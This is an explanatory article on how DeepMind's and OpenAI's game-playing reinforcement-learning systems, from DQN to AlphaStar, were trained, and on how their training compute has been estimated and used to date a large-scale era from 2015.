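# Game-playing reinforcement learning and the start of the large-scale compute era, 2013 to 2019

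## How did the game-playing systems learn, from DQN to AlphaStar?

Between 2013 and 2019, the AI laboratories DeepMind and OpenAI built programs that learned to play games. Most played as well as expert humans or better. DeepMind began with Atari video games, moved to the board games Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), and finished with the strategy game StarCraft II. OpenAI worked on Dota 2, a team game with many professional players. Some of these programs used far more computation than any earlier machine-learning system, and researchers later dated the start of a new era of large-scale training to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program of late 2015.

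All of these systems used reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn more reward. In a game, the reward can be points or a win at the end. A neural network chooses the actions. It is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, which training changes in small steps to improve the outputs. The network can output a policy, which gives the probability of each move, or a value, which estimates the expected result from a position. Most of the systems generated their own practice games through self-play, in which they played against copies or past versions of themselves. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a system's final training run, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication.

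### DQN: values from pixels

Reinforcement learning with neural networks had one famous early success, the 1992 backgammon program TD-Gammon. Attempts to repeat it in chess and Go were less successful, and theorists showed that combining the standard algorithms with neural networks could make the estimates diverge, so most researchers switched to simpler functions. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) returned to neural networks with a system called a deep Q-network, or DQN.

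DQN takes in the last four screen images, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and puts out one number for each action the joystick allows. That number, Q(s, a), estimates the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. Suppose the program takes action a, collects reward r and arrives in a new situation s′. The network already holds an opinion about the best action a′ available there, so a better estimate for the original action is

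r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum runs over all the possible next actions, and the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. Training shrinks the squared difference between Q(s, a) and this target. If the game has just ended, the target is r alone. The awkward part is that the target comes from the network's own earlier weights. Only r carries fresh information from the game, and the rest is one guess correcting another.

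Mnih and colleagues kept training stable with experience replay. The program stored each step (situation, action, reward, next situation) in a memory of the latest million frames and trained on random samples of 32 steps from it, rather than on the most recent steps. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so random sampling made the training data more varied, and each step could be used many times. It also broke a feedback loop in which a program that favors moving left collects data mostly from the left, and training on that data alone can reinforce the habit. To explore, the program chose all its actions at random at first, and a tenth of them at random after the first million frames.

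The team used the same network design and nearly the same settings on seven games, training for 10 million frames on each. The average scores were very uneven:

| Game | Random play | DQN | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 0 | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | −20.4 | 20 | −3 |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Q\*bert | 157 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 110 | 1,705 | 28,010 |
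| Space Invaders | 179 | 581 | 3,690 |

The human figure is one expert's median score after about two hours on each game, so it is a modest standard. DQN beat it on three games and beat all earlier learning methods on six, but on Space Invaders an evolutionary method with a hand-built object detector did better. Mnih and colleagues attributed DQN's worst results to those games' need for long-term strategy. Go also needs such a strategy, and DeepMind added search to handle it.

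### AlphaGo: human games, self-play and search

A chess position offers about 35 legal moves, and a game lasts about 80 moves. A Go position offers about 250, and a game lasts about 150, which rules out exhaustive search. Go positions are also hard to score by rule of thumb. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) described how AlphaGo used a policy network to narrow the moves it considered and a value network to judge positions without playing them out.

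AlphaGo's policy network first learned to predict human moves from 30 million positions taken from an online Go server. It predicted 57.0% of moves correctly on positions it had not seen, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system. The network then played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. After each game, training made the winner's moves more probable and the loser's less so. The improved network won more than 80% of its games against the version trained only on human moves.

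The value network, which predicts the winner from a position, was harder to train. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone but share the same result, and a network trained on whole human games memorised the results. Its error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. So the team generated about 30 million games of self-play and took a single position from each. The error was then nearly the same on training data (0.226) as on new data (0.234).

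During play, AlphaGo combines its policy and value networks using Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). Each simulation starts from the current board and works down the tree of possible moves, always taking the move with the highest Q + u. Q is the average evaluation of the positions reached through that move, and u is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the policy network's probability for the move and N is the number of earlier visits. Moves that the policy network favours get tried early, and their bonus shrinks as visits add up. When a simulation reaches a new position, AlphaGo scores it with the value network and also by playing a quick game to the end with a crude, fast policy (a "rollout"). It averages the two scores and uses the result to update Q for each move on the path. When time runs out, it plays the most visited move.

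Self-play was only part of what made AlphaGo strong. The match program took its candidate moves from a policy network trained to imitate humans, and self-play influenced its play only through the value network. The policy network trained by self-play was stronger on its own, but the imitative one worked better inside the search, presumably, as Silver and colleagues suggest, because humans consider a more diverse set of good moves.

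AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the reigning European champion and a 2-dan professional, 5–0 in formal games played on 5–9 October 2015. No program had previously beaten a professional at full-sized Go without a handicap. Each player had an hour plus overtime in the formal games. They also played five informal games at a much faster pace, of which Fan won two. Fan had chosen the conditions, and both sides had agreed beforehand that only the formal games would count.

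A stronger version of AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in Seoul between 9 and 15 March 2016. It won four games to one, with Lee winning the fourth. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* later reported that this version used larger networks and that its value network learned from fast games played by the whole program, including its search, rather than by the policy network alone. The team repeated this procedure several times, and each round used games from a better player.

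### AlphaGo Zero: search as the teacher

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in October 2017, used that idea as its entire training method. It uses no human games or rollouts, and it combines AlphaGo's separate policy and value networks into one. For a board position s, the network returns move probabilities p and an estimate v of who will win.

The weights start out random, so the first games are nonsense. At each turn the program runs 1,600 search simulations, guided by p and v in much the way described above, and the visit counts at the end give a second list of move probabilities, π. These are usually much better than p, because the search has looked ahead and the raw network has not. The program picks its move from π. For the first 30 moves it does so in proportion to the visits, so that the games vary, and some added noise gives every opening move a chance. When the game ends, the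 rules give the outcome z, which is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. Every position then becomes a training example (s, π, z), and the network's weights change so as to reduce

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises a wrong forecast of the winner. The middle term, called cross-entropy, is smallest when p matches π, so it trains the network to propose immediately the moves that it previously needed a search to find. The last term, with c set at 0.0001, keeps the weights θ small to prevent memorising. The better network makes the next search stronger, which yields a better π to learn from, and the loop repeats. Without the outcomes z, nothing in the loop would depend on who actually wins.

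As safeguards, the training loop samples only from the latest 500,000 self-play games and tests each new network before using it to generate more. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network plays 400 games against the best one so far and replaces it only if it wins more than 55%.

DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero twice. The shorter run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games. After 36 hours, the system surpassed the level of the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100–0 under the two-hour time controls used in the Seoul match. The longer run used a bigger network and produced 29 million games in 40 days. The resulting system beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. AlphaGo Master had beaten leading professionals 60–0 online in January 2017 and the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, 3–0 that May.

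The 100–0 score alone can't show whether human data had been holding the program back, because the network design had also changed. When Silver and colleagues tested designs on identical data, using a newer type of network (a residual network) added over 600 points on the Elo rating scale, and merging policy and value into one network added about 600 more. A gap of 200 points already means that the stronger side wins about three games in four. The match against Master is a fairer comparison, since Master shared the algorithm and network design but started from human games and kept hand-made input features and rollouts. AlphaGo Zero was rated 327 points above Master. Self-play also did better in another test. A network of the same design, trained only to imitate humans, predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero but lost to it once AlphaGo Zero had trained by self-play for a day.

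The claim that AlphaGo Zero learned "without human knowledge" needs some qualification. The program had the exact rules of Go, which it used in every search, and it exploited the fact that a Go board looks the same rotated or reflected. It also continued to depend on search. The final network rated 5,185 with search but 3,055 without it, slightly below the 2015 AlphaGo.

A Go program can become strong without using search in training, though nobody had found a way to do this in 2017. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (Liu and Wang, 2026) describes a program trained with a descendant of DQN's method, using Q-values, replay and self-play but no search. It reached about the level of the original AlphaGo after five months on seven graphics processors.

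### AlphaZero: one algorithm for three games

AlphaZero removed most of what still tied the method to Go. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) dropped the rotations and reflections, because pawns move only forward and castling differs between the two sides of the board. They had the value estimate an expected result, since chess games can end in a draw. They also dropped the 55% test and continually updated a single network, which always played the next games. They used the same settings for all three games, except for the amount of exploration noise, which they scaled to the number of legal moves.

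The algorithm became general, but DeepMind still trained a separate network from scratch for each game, and the chess network could not play shogi.

In 100-game matches, AlphaZero beat the chess program Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, and the shogi program Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. At Go, it beat the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days 60–40, but did not play the version trained for 40 days. Each side had one minute per move. Stockfish ran on 64 processor threads with one gigabyte of memory for stored positions, while AlphaZero ran on four of Google's specialised AI chips. Because the hardware differed and the engines could not save time on easy moves for harder ones, the exact margin is weak evidence of their relative strength. The difference in how they searched is more informative, as AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second and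 Stockfish about 70 million.

### OpenAI Five: a known method on long, hidden games

Go, chess and shogi suit look-ahead search because both players see the whole board and the program can compute exactly what each move does. Dota 2 has neither property. Two teams of five "heroes" fight over a map, and each team sees only the parts near its own units. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and a program acting on every fourth frame makes some 20,000 decisions per game. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) addressed these difficulties by running an existing algorithm at a very large scale.

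The algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), is a policy-gradient method, which means it adjusts the policy directly. After a stretch of play, training raises the probability of actions that led to more reward than the value estimate predicted and lowers the probability of those that led to less. PPO also limits how far one batch of experience can shift the policy, so that a run of lucky results doesn't ruin it. OpenAI Five does no search. A network of about 159 million parameters takes in about 16,000 numbers describing what the team can see and outputs an action, and five copies of it control the five heroes. Because much of the game is hidden from the team, the network uses an LSTM to keep a memory from one step to the next. In training, OpenAI Five played against its own latest version in 80% of games and against older versions in the rest.

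A single win or loss after 20,000 decisions gives a program little to learn from, so the team also rewarded intermediate events such as collecting resources, and penalised a hero's death. They chose these rewards by hand from their knowledge of the game. Berner and colleagues also took a trained agent that considered rewards about three minutes ahead and lengthened that horizon. The win rate kept rising up to the longest setting they tried, between six and twelve minutes.

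Fresh data also mattered, almost the opposite of what DQN had shown. Training on data only a few minutes old slowed learning considerably, and using each sample two or three times could halve its speed. The team therefore had players send in data about once a minute, and optimisers used each sample roughly once, in batches of one to three million time steps. Training ran from June 2018 to April 2019. Whenever the game or the network changed, the engineers transferred the old weights into the new version, a procedure they called surgery, and continued training.

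On 13 April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0 in a restricted version of Dota 2, with 17 of the 117 heroes and without items that let a player control several units at once. Hand-written scripts bought OpenAI Five's items and chose the order of its new abilities. The program received all its information as data at every step, while a human has to click around the map to gather it. It reacted in 217 milliseconds on average, slightly faster than the typical human reaction time of about 250 milliseconds to visual cues.

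The following week OpenAI let the public play against the program, to see whether inventive opponents could find a weakness. The program won 99.4% of 7,257 games, or about 99% if the 3,140 abandoned games counted as wins are excluded. Twenty-nine teams beat it, 42 times in all.

### AlphaStar: imitation and a league

StarCraft II also has a hidden map and long games, but plain self-play handles it badly because its strategies can beat each other in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. A program that only plays its latest self may cycle through the same strategies indefinitely, forgetting old counters as it learns new ones. New strategies can also be hard to discover. For example, a program that has learned to fight with ground units will get worse if it switches to aircraft, until it masters a long sequence of steps that random exploration will almost never produce.

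In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues returned to human games to help their program, AlphaStar, discover strategies. They first trained it to imitate 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. During the reinforcement learning that followed, a penalty kept the policy close to this starting point, and extra rewards encouraged it to follow build orders sampled from human games. In a smaller test, an agent with all this help reached a rating of 1,540, while one with no human data reached 149, below the 418 of the game's "very easy" built-in opponent. AlphaGo Zero had learned Go without human data, but the StarCraft II agent played very poorly without it, at least with that much training.

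Because some strategies beat one another in circles, the team trained a league of agents. The main agents, one for each of the game's three races, play partly against themselves and partly against saved past players, with more games against the opponents that beat them most often. In the basic formula, an opponent's weight is (1 − x) raised to a power, where x is the agent's chance of winning, so a player it always beats drops out of the schedule. "Main exploiters" train only to beat the main agents, which exposes flaws for the main agents to fix. "League exploiters" look for strategies that no agent in the league can counter. In the smaller test, adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,824. Pure self-play rated almost as high as the mixed schedule (1,519 against 1,540) but forgot more. Its lowest win rate against its own past versions averaged 46%, compared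 with 71% for the mixed schedule.

DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) reports that an early version beat the professionals Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0 each in December 2018. These games used one map and one race, Protoss, which TLO did not usually play. The program could see everything visible on the map at once, without moving a camera. A prototype that had to move the camera, trained for seven days, then lost an exhibition game to MaNa. DeepMind credited the 5–0 wins to better decisions and not to the interface or faster clicking. That explanation is hard to accept in full, because DeepMind later clarified that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions sometimes exceeded those of both players.

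The final version of AlphaStar, after 44 days of league training, played under tighter conditions. It used a camera view, could make at most 22 distinct actions in any five seconds, and played with delays. A professional player had approved the whole set-up. It kept some advantages, such as being able to select units anywhere on the map. A separate agent for each of the three races played on four maps through the official online matchmaking system, under anonymous accounts. All three agents reached Grandmaster, the top league, and were rated above 99.8% of ranked players on the European server. After the imitation stage alone, AlphaStar had been rated above 84% of ranked players.

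These were ladder games, though, not a match against a champion. Each final agent played only 30 of them, against opponents who did not know they were playing AlphaStar. Vinyals and colleagues note that such a test does not measure how well the program would do against people who could study it and play it again, as the public could with OpenAI Five.

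## How much compute did each system use, and which set records?

Most of the papers describe a network and its hardware but don't give the total training compute, so other researchers have had to estimate it. They use two methods, which Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez set out for OpenAI in *AI and Compute* (2018).

### Counting operations or counting chips

The first method counts operations. When a network processes one input, in what researchers call a forward pass, nearly all the work consists of multiplications, each followed by an addition. To learn from that input, the network also needs a backward pass, which works out how to change each weight. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, from a research group that tracks the growth of AI, puts the cost of a backward pass at about two forward passes. Each layer has to compute one set of corrections for its own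 weights and another to hand back to the layer before. Hence

training compute ≈ 3 × FLOP per forward pass × training examples processed

For DQN, Amodei and Hernandez counted 1.23 million multiply-adds in the first layer and 0.66 million in each of the next two, or 2.55 million in all. A multiply-add is two FLOP, and training made 5 million updates on batches of 32 examples:

3 × (2 × 2.55 × 10⁶) × (5 × 10⁶ × 32) ≈ 2.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP

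OpenAI's rounded estimate of DQN's training compute is 2.3 × 10¹⁵ floating-point operations. The calculation assumes three input images, but DQN used four. With four, the first layer needs 1.64 million multiply-adds, which raises the total to 2.8 × 10¹⁵, the figure now in Epoch's database.

The second method multiplies the number of chips by the training time, the chips' peak speed and their utilisation, which is the share of peak speed they reach. Chips fall short of peak speed because they spend much of their time waiting for data. OpenAI usually assumed 33% utilisation for graphics processors (GPUs).

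AlphaStar shows how this works and how it can go wrong. Vinyals and colleagues trained 12 agents for 44 days, or 3.8 million seconds, each on 32 of Google's third-generation AI chips, called TPUs. Google mounts these chips four to a board, and a board peaks at about 4.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. If "32 TPUs" means 32 boards, then at 33% utilisation the total is

12 × 32 × 3.8 × 10⁶ × 4.2 × 10¹⁴ × 0.33 ≈ 2.0 × 10²³ FLOP

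If it means 32 single chips, the total is a quarter of that, about 5 × 10²². Epoch lists 384 chips for AlphaStar, which is 12 × 32 and fits the single-chip reading. But its total of 1.1 × 10²³ is about twice what those chips would deliver at 33% utilization.

Counting operations and estimating from hardware use often give similar results. For AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that made neural networks popular, OpenAI got 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by the first method and 5.0 × 10¹⁷ by the second. OpenAI aimed to be right within a factor of two or three. Epoch AI prefers to count operations where it can because hardware utilisation varies, ranging from 30% to 75% in its own tests on single GPUs. Epoch's *Estimation* gives each entry a 90% range of a factor of 3, 10 or 31 in either direction, depending on how much guessing the estimate required.

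### The records

The table uses Epoch AI's database from August 2026. AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Lee are the versions that beat Fan Hui and Lee Sedol. A system sets a record if its training compute exceeds that of every model published before it. The last column shows whether each system sets a record when the compute used to play practice games is included, as it was in earlier estimates.

| System | Published | Epoch's estimate (FLOP) | Largest earlier figure | Record? | With self-play counted? |
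|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | Dec 2013 | 2.8 × 10¹⁵ | 2.6 × 10¹⁸ (DistBelief language model) | No | No |
| AlphaGo Fan | Oct 2015 | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 3.0 × 10²⁰ (SNM-skip) | Narrowly | Yes |
| AlphaGo Lee | Jan 2016 | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 3.8 × 10²⁰ (AlphaGo Fan) | Yes | Yes |
| AlphaGo Master | Oct 2017 | 3.4 × 10²⁰ | 6.6 × 10²¹ (GNMT) | No | Yes, dated from its January 2017 games |
| AlphaGo Zero | Oct 2017 | 6.5 × 10²⁰ | 6.6 × 10²¹ (GNMT) | No | Yes |
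| AlphaZero | Dec 2017 | 1.1 × 10²⁰ | 6.6 × 10²¹ (GNMT) | No | Probably not |
| AlphaStar | Oct 2019 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 3.3 × 10²² (T5-11B) | Yes | Probably not |
| OpenAI Five | Dec 2019 | 6.7 × 10²² | 1.1 × 10²³ (AlphaStar) | No | No |

DQN was tiny even for its time. AlexNet had used about 170 times as much compute a year earlier.

It is uncertain whether several of the other systems set records. AlphaGo Fan used about a quarter more compute than SNM-skip, a language model from December 2014, but that difference is far smaller than the error in either estimate. AlphaGo Lee, which used five times as much compute as AlphaGo Fan, is the first of these systems to set a record by a comfortable margin.

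The figure for GNMT, Google's translation system, is partly a guess. OpenAI estimated the compute for the version in Google's paper, then multiplied it by about 32 because the production version used 100 to 1,000 times more data but went through it once instead of ten times. Without that multiplier, GNMT's figure would be about 2 × 10²⁰. Another Google project, NASv3, would then hold the 2017 record at 2.2 × 10²¹, and Epoch's figures for AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero would still be lower than the record.

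OpenAI Five misses the compute record mainly because of its publication date. When it beat the Dota 2 world champions in April 2019, the largest figure in Epoch's list was 8.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, for an image classifier. OpenAI Five used nearly eight times that, but its paper came out in December, six weeks after AlphaStar's. If AlphaStar actually used 5 × 10²² FLOP, OpenAI Five set a record even when dated by its paper.

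### Does self-play count as training?

*Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024), an earlier Epoch report, described AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero as the first two models above 10²³ FLOP, with more than ten times the compute of any model before them. Epoch's current figures for both are at least 150 times lower.

The training compute figure for AlphaZero has also been revised down. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) counted AlphaZero as a record after excluding AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. Its figure must then have been higher than GNMT's, but GNMT's is now about 60 times higher than AlphaZero's.

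Epoch AI's *Changelog* gives no reason for the revision. The most likely explanation is that the new figures cover only the updates to the network's weights and omit the games that produced the training data. This is an inference, but the arithmetic strongly supports it.

Take AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run. The network had 40 blocks of two layers each, and every layer performed 3 × 3 × 256 × 256 multiply-adds at each of the board's 361 points, so a forward pass cost about 3.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP. Training processed 3.1 million batches of 2,048 positions, about 6.35 billion positions in all:

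weight updates: 3 × 3.4 × 10¹⁰ × 6.35 × 10⁹ ≈ 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP

This is exactly Epoch's current figure. For the self-play, *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* (2018) assumes an average of 211 moves per game. The run produced 29 million games, with 1,600 simulations for each move and roughly one forward pass for each simulation:

self-play: 29 × 10⁶ × 211 × 1,600 × 3.4 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP

The second result is somewhat high because some simulations end in positions that need no new evaluation, but it is still in line with the older estimates. OpenAI estimated that training AlphaGo Zero took 300,000 times as much compute as training AlexNet, or about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

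AlphaZero's hardware supports the same conclusion. Epoch lists 5,064 chips, of which Silver and colleagues used 5,000 to play games and 64 to update the network. The Go run took 34 hours, according to their 2017 paper. Performing 1.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP in that time would require 14 trillion operations a second from each of the 64 training chips, about 30% of their peak speed, which is a normal utilisation. If the work were spread over all 5,064 chips, each would run at less than 1% of peak.

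Estimates that include AlphaZero's self-play depend on which version of the paper they use. Yamashita (2019), in *AlphaZero paper difference between 2017 and 2018*, noticed that the first version reports a 34-hour Go run with 21 million games, while the second reports a 13-day run with 140 million. Both versions give 700,000 batches of weight updates. Yamashita asked whether this was a typing error. The longer run would multiply the self-play compute by almost seven and could put AlphaZero level with AlphaGo Zero, but it would not change the compute for weight updates.

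Search greatly increases the compute needed for self-play. AlphaGo Zero ran about 1,600 forward passes to choose a move, then trained on the resulting position about once, which took the equivalent of three forward passes. OpenAI Five did no search, so it needed one forward pass to act and the equivalent of about three to learn from the result. Counting its self-play therefore adds roughly a third to its training compute. DQN replayed old experience many times, so counting the compute it used to play adds only about 2%. Whether the compute used for playing is counted thus makes an enormous difference to the figures for AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero but hardly affects the others.

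Counting self-play also changes how AlphaGo Zero compares with language models. Language models such as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, learn from text that people have already written, so their compute totals don't include the work of writing it. AlphaGo Zero had to use compute to generate its training data by playing against itself. Its weight updates alone took about a third of GPT-2's 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, but with self-play included, it used between 70 and 170 times as much compute as GPT-2.

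Self-play games could reasonably count as synthetic data rather than training, since Epoch's data, as DataHub republishes it, has a separate field for the compute used to generate synthetic training data. But Epoch does not seem to apply such a rule consistently. Its figure for NASv3, a project that searched for good network designs, is 2.2 × 10²¹, close to OpenAI's count of 1.9 × 10²¹, which includes training all 12,800 candidate networks. If the candidates count, the games that AlphaGo Zero learned from arguably should too.

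The totals that include self-play better measure how much computation DeepMind needed to produce the system, because the network could not have learned without those games.

### Why games could absorb so much compute

In most machine learning of the time, extra chips soon stopped helping. OpenAI found that most results from 2012 to 2014 used between one and eight GPUs, and that large-scale results from 2014 to 2016 used 10 to 100. Training was usually spread over many chips by splitting each batch of examples among them. But the updates still had to happen one after another, since each starts from the weights left by the last, and making the batches larger brought diminishing returns.

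Self-play games can run in parallel, because a machine needs only a recent copy of the weights to play a whole game by itself. *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* uses this to estimate the hardware behind the three-day run, which Silver and colleagues did not report. The run produced 4.9 million games, at about 0.4 seconds a move on a machine with four TPUs. One such machine would have taken 13 years, so DeepMind would have needed about 1,595 of them, or 6,380 TPUs, to finish in three days.

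The weight updates needed only 64 GPUs. Epoch lists 5,064 chips for AlphaZero, the most it records for any model before GPT-3 in 2020.

Training also required data. AlphaGo's first policy network went through a fixed set of about 30 million positions from human games nearly 200 times during training. AlphaGo Zero's longer run generated about 6 billion new positions without human labelling, and it could have generated more if DeepMind had kept the machines running.

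This depends on an accurate simulator that takes little compute to run. Go is close to ideal, because updating the board takes almost no computation and nearly all the computation goes into the network. OpenAI expected other applications to use parallel hardware on this scale too, and named searching for network designs and training with very large batches as two ways to do it.

### The same strength for less

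The first system to reach a given level was rarely efficient. In a 2020 analysis for OpenAI, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown estimated that AlphaZero needed one-eighth as much compute as AlphaGo Zero to reach the same level. They also found that OpenAI Five Rerun, a second version of the Dota 2 program, surpassed the original with one-fifth as much. Epoch's figures give a similar ratio for the Dota 2 systems, with 6.7 × 10²² FLOP for OpenAI Five and 1.3 × 10²² for the rerun.

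Some of the Dota 2 saving came from starting the rerun from scratch with a design that the original had reached only after many changes. The AlphaZero estimate is less certain. AlphaZero's published match was against the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero, which used about a twelfth as much compute for self-play as the 40-day version. If Hernandez and Brown used the 40-day run as their baseline, they overstated the gain.

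A few GPUs can also use a lot of compute if they run for long enough. Liu and Wang trained their search-free Go program on seven GPUs for five months, or about 90 million GPU-seconds. If each GPU performed 3 × 10¹³ useful operations a second, which is plausible for recent hardware, the total would be nearly 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, several times Epoch's figure for AlphaGo Fan.

### When language models overtook AlphaGo Zero

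If self-play is included, AlphaGo Zero stayed at or near the top in training compute for two and a half to four years. According to Rahman and colleagues, the next model on a similar scale was Google's chatbot Meena in January 2020, which Epoch estimates used 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP. GPT-3 followed in May 2020 with 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP.

Whether GPT-3 used more compute than AlphaGo Zero depends on the estimate. It used about twice as much if OpenAI's figure for AlphaGo Zero is right, and 1.5 times as much according to a 2021 analysis by Alex Lyzhov, cited by Sevilla and colleagues. If AlphaGo Zero used the 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP calculated above, GPT-3 used slightly less. All three results are within the usual error of a factor of two or three, so 2020 is a reasonable but uncertain date for when AlphaGo Zero was passed. By October 2021 there was little doubt, as Microsoft and Nvidia's Megatron-Turing NLG had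 used 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, more than twice the highest of these estimates for AlphaGo Zero.

GNMT, a language system, used ten times as much compute for weight updates as AlphaGo Zero, and did so a year before AlphaGo Zero appeared. By this measure, game-playing systems had no lead for language systems to overtake.

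## Why was a separate era dated from 2015, and does the dating hold up?

Two early attempts to measure the growth of training compute gave almost opposite answers. In 2018, Amodei and Hernandez of OpenAI drew a trend through 15 systems, from AlexNet in 2012 to AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero in 2017. Compute had grown about 300,000-fold in five years, doubling every 3.4 months. If it had followed Moore's law and doubled roughly every two years, it would have grown about sixfold. They thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would end soon.

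By 2021 the rapid growth in compute seemed to have ended already. Sevilla and colleagues cite an analysis from that year by Alex Lyzhov, who added seven newer models to OpenAI's list. GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, had used only about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, the largest of 2017. The largest model's compute had therefore doubled less than once in three years, after doubling about ten times in the three years before. A model on OpenAI's trend line would by then have needed around 100 times GPT-3's compute, which Lyzhov thought would cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion.

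AlphaGo Zero is near the end of OpenAI's trend line and at the start of Lyzhov's comparison, so its very high compute total makes growth look faster before 2017 and slower afterwards. Most of that compute went to self-play. If only the weight updates count, compute doubled about every six months between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero. This doesn't refute OpenAI's result, because the rough figure for Google's translation system GNMT still implies a doubling every three and a half months up to 2016.

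OpenAI had also picked well-known results that used a lot of compute for their time. Its trend line therefore describes projects near the top of the field, whose compute use may grow at a different rate from that of ordinary projects.

### One trend or two?

Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 "milestone" systems published between 1952 and early 2022. Each had to learn from data, report experimental results, advance the state of the art and be notable, for example by having more than 1,000 citations. The team used its own judgement to choose systems from 2020 onwards, because these had little time to gather citations.

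They fitted three trends:

| Trend | Period | Models | Doubling time | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deep learning | 1952–2010 | 19 | 21.3 months | 17.0–29.3 |
| Main trend ("regular-scale") | 2010–2022 | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3–9.0 |
| Large-scale models | Sept 2015–2022 | 16 | 9.9 months | 7.7–17.1 |

Other versions of the fit put 19 or 20 models in the large-scale group. This group starts with AlphaGo Fan and gives the Large-Scale Era its name. The main trend continues below it at about the same rate before and after 2016.

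Splitting the models this way could explain why OpenAI and Lyzhov found different growth rates. OpenAI's list began with ordinary models and ended with large-scale ones, so the line through it was steeper than the main trend. Lyzhov compared one large-scale model with another and so found the slower growth within that group.

A single trend could also explain the numbers. Sevilla and colleagues considered one in which compute doubled every four months until the end of 2017 and every five months after that. They preferred two trends, partly because OpenAI's single trend had failed to predict what came after 2017, and partly because they thought companies had sharply raised their spending. By their own figures, separating out the large-scale models explains only part of the difference between their result and OpenAI's. Between AlexNet and AlphaZero, compute doubled every 3.7 months across all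 models and every 4.5 months across the regular-scale ones alone, still faster than the 5.7 months for the full period. The rest of the difference comes from the years covered and the systems sampled.

### Choosing the large-scale models

The team first picked out the large-scale models by eye, looking at a chart. They then looked for a rule that would select the same ones, and settled on a Z-score:

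Z = (log C − μ) / σ

A model's Z is the number of standard deviations by which its log training compute exceeds the mean for systems published within about two years of it. From 2016 on, a model with Z of at least 0.76 counts as large-scale. The researchers chose this threshold to match their first impression, so it can't serve as independent evidence that the impression was right.

They also tried lower thresholds. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 increased the group from 20 models to 26 and its doubling time from 10.3 months to 10.7. At 0.54, the group had 32 models and a doubling time of 11.6 months. So the growth rate does not depend much on the threshold. But the top part of a single distribution of models would also have a growth rate, and probably a fairly stable one.

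A better test is to compare the share of models above the threshold with the share expected if there were no separate group. If log compute followed a bell curve, about 22% of models would score above 0.76. In the paper, 20 of the 83 models from 2016 on did, or 24%. Two distinct groups should also have few models between them, but 12 of the 83 score between 0.54 and 0.76, where a bell curve would put about six. The numbers are small, and the true distribution may not be a bell curve, but I don't see the gap I would expect from a separate trend.

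 Sevilla and colleagues themselves listed 13 systems, OpenAI Five among them, that could reasonably go on either side of the line.

Sevilla and colleagues write in the paper's conclusion that they are "not confident" in the distinction, and in a summary for Epoch's website they list the three eras among their "more speculative contributions".

### The AlphaGo outliers

Game-playing systems supposedly began the new trend, but Sevilla and colleagues found no consistent trend among them. A fit to 13 systems gave a doubling time of 4.5 months, with a 95% range from −4.1 to 35.5 months. A negative doubling time means that compute was shrinking, so the fit did not establish whether compute was growing or shrinking. They suggested that the data were too sparse, that different games behave like different fields, or that nobody had advanced game-playing systems as steadily as vision or language systems.

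In their analysis of record-setting models, a steady growth rate explained 66% of the variation in (log) compute after 2016 with AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero included, and 93% without them. The team preferred the version without them, which gives a doubling time of 7.5 months, nearly the same as the 7.2 months for records between 2009 and 2016. On this reading, the pace of record-setting hardly changed in 2015, but the level of compute rose from about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP at the end of the earlier line to about 10²¹ at the start of the later one.

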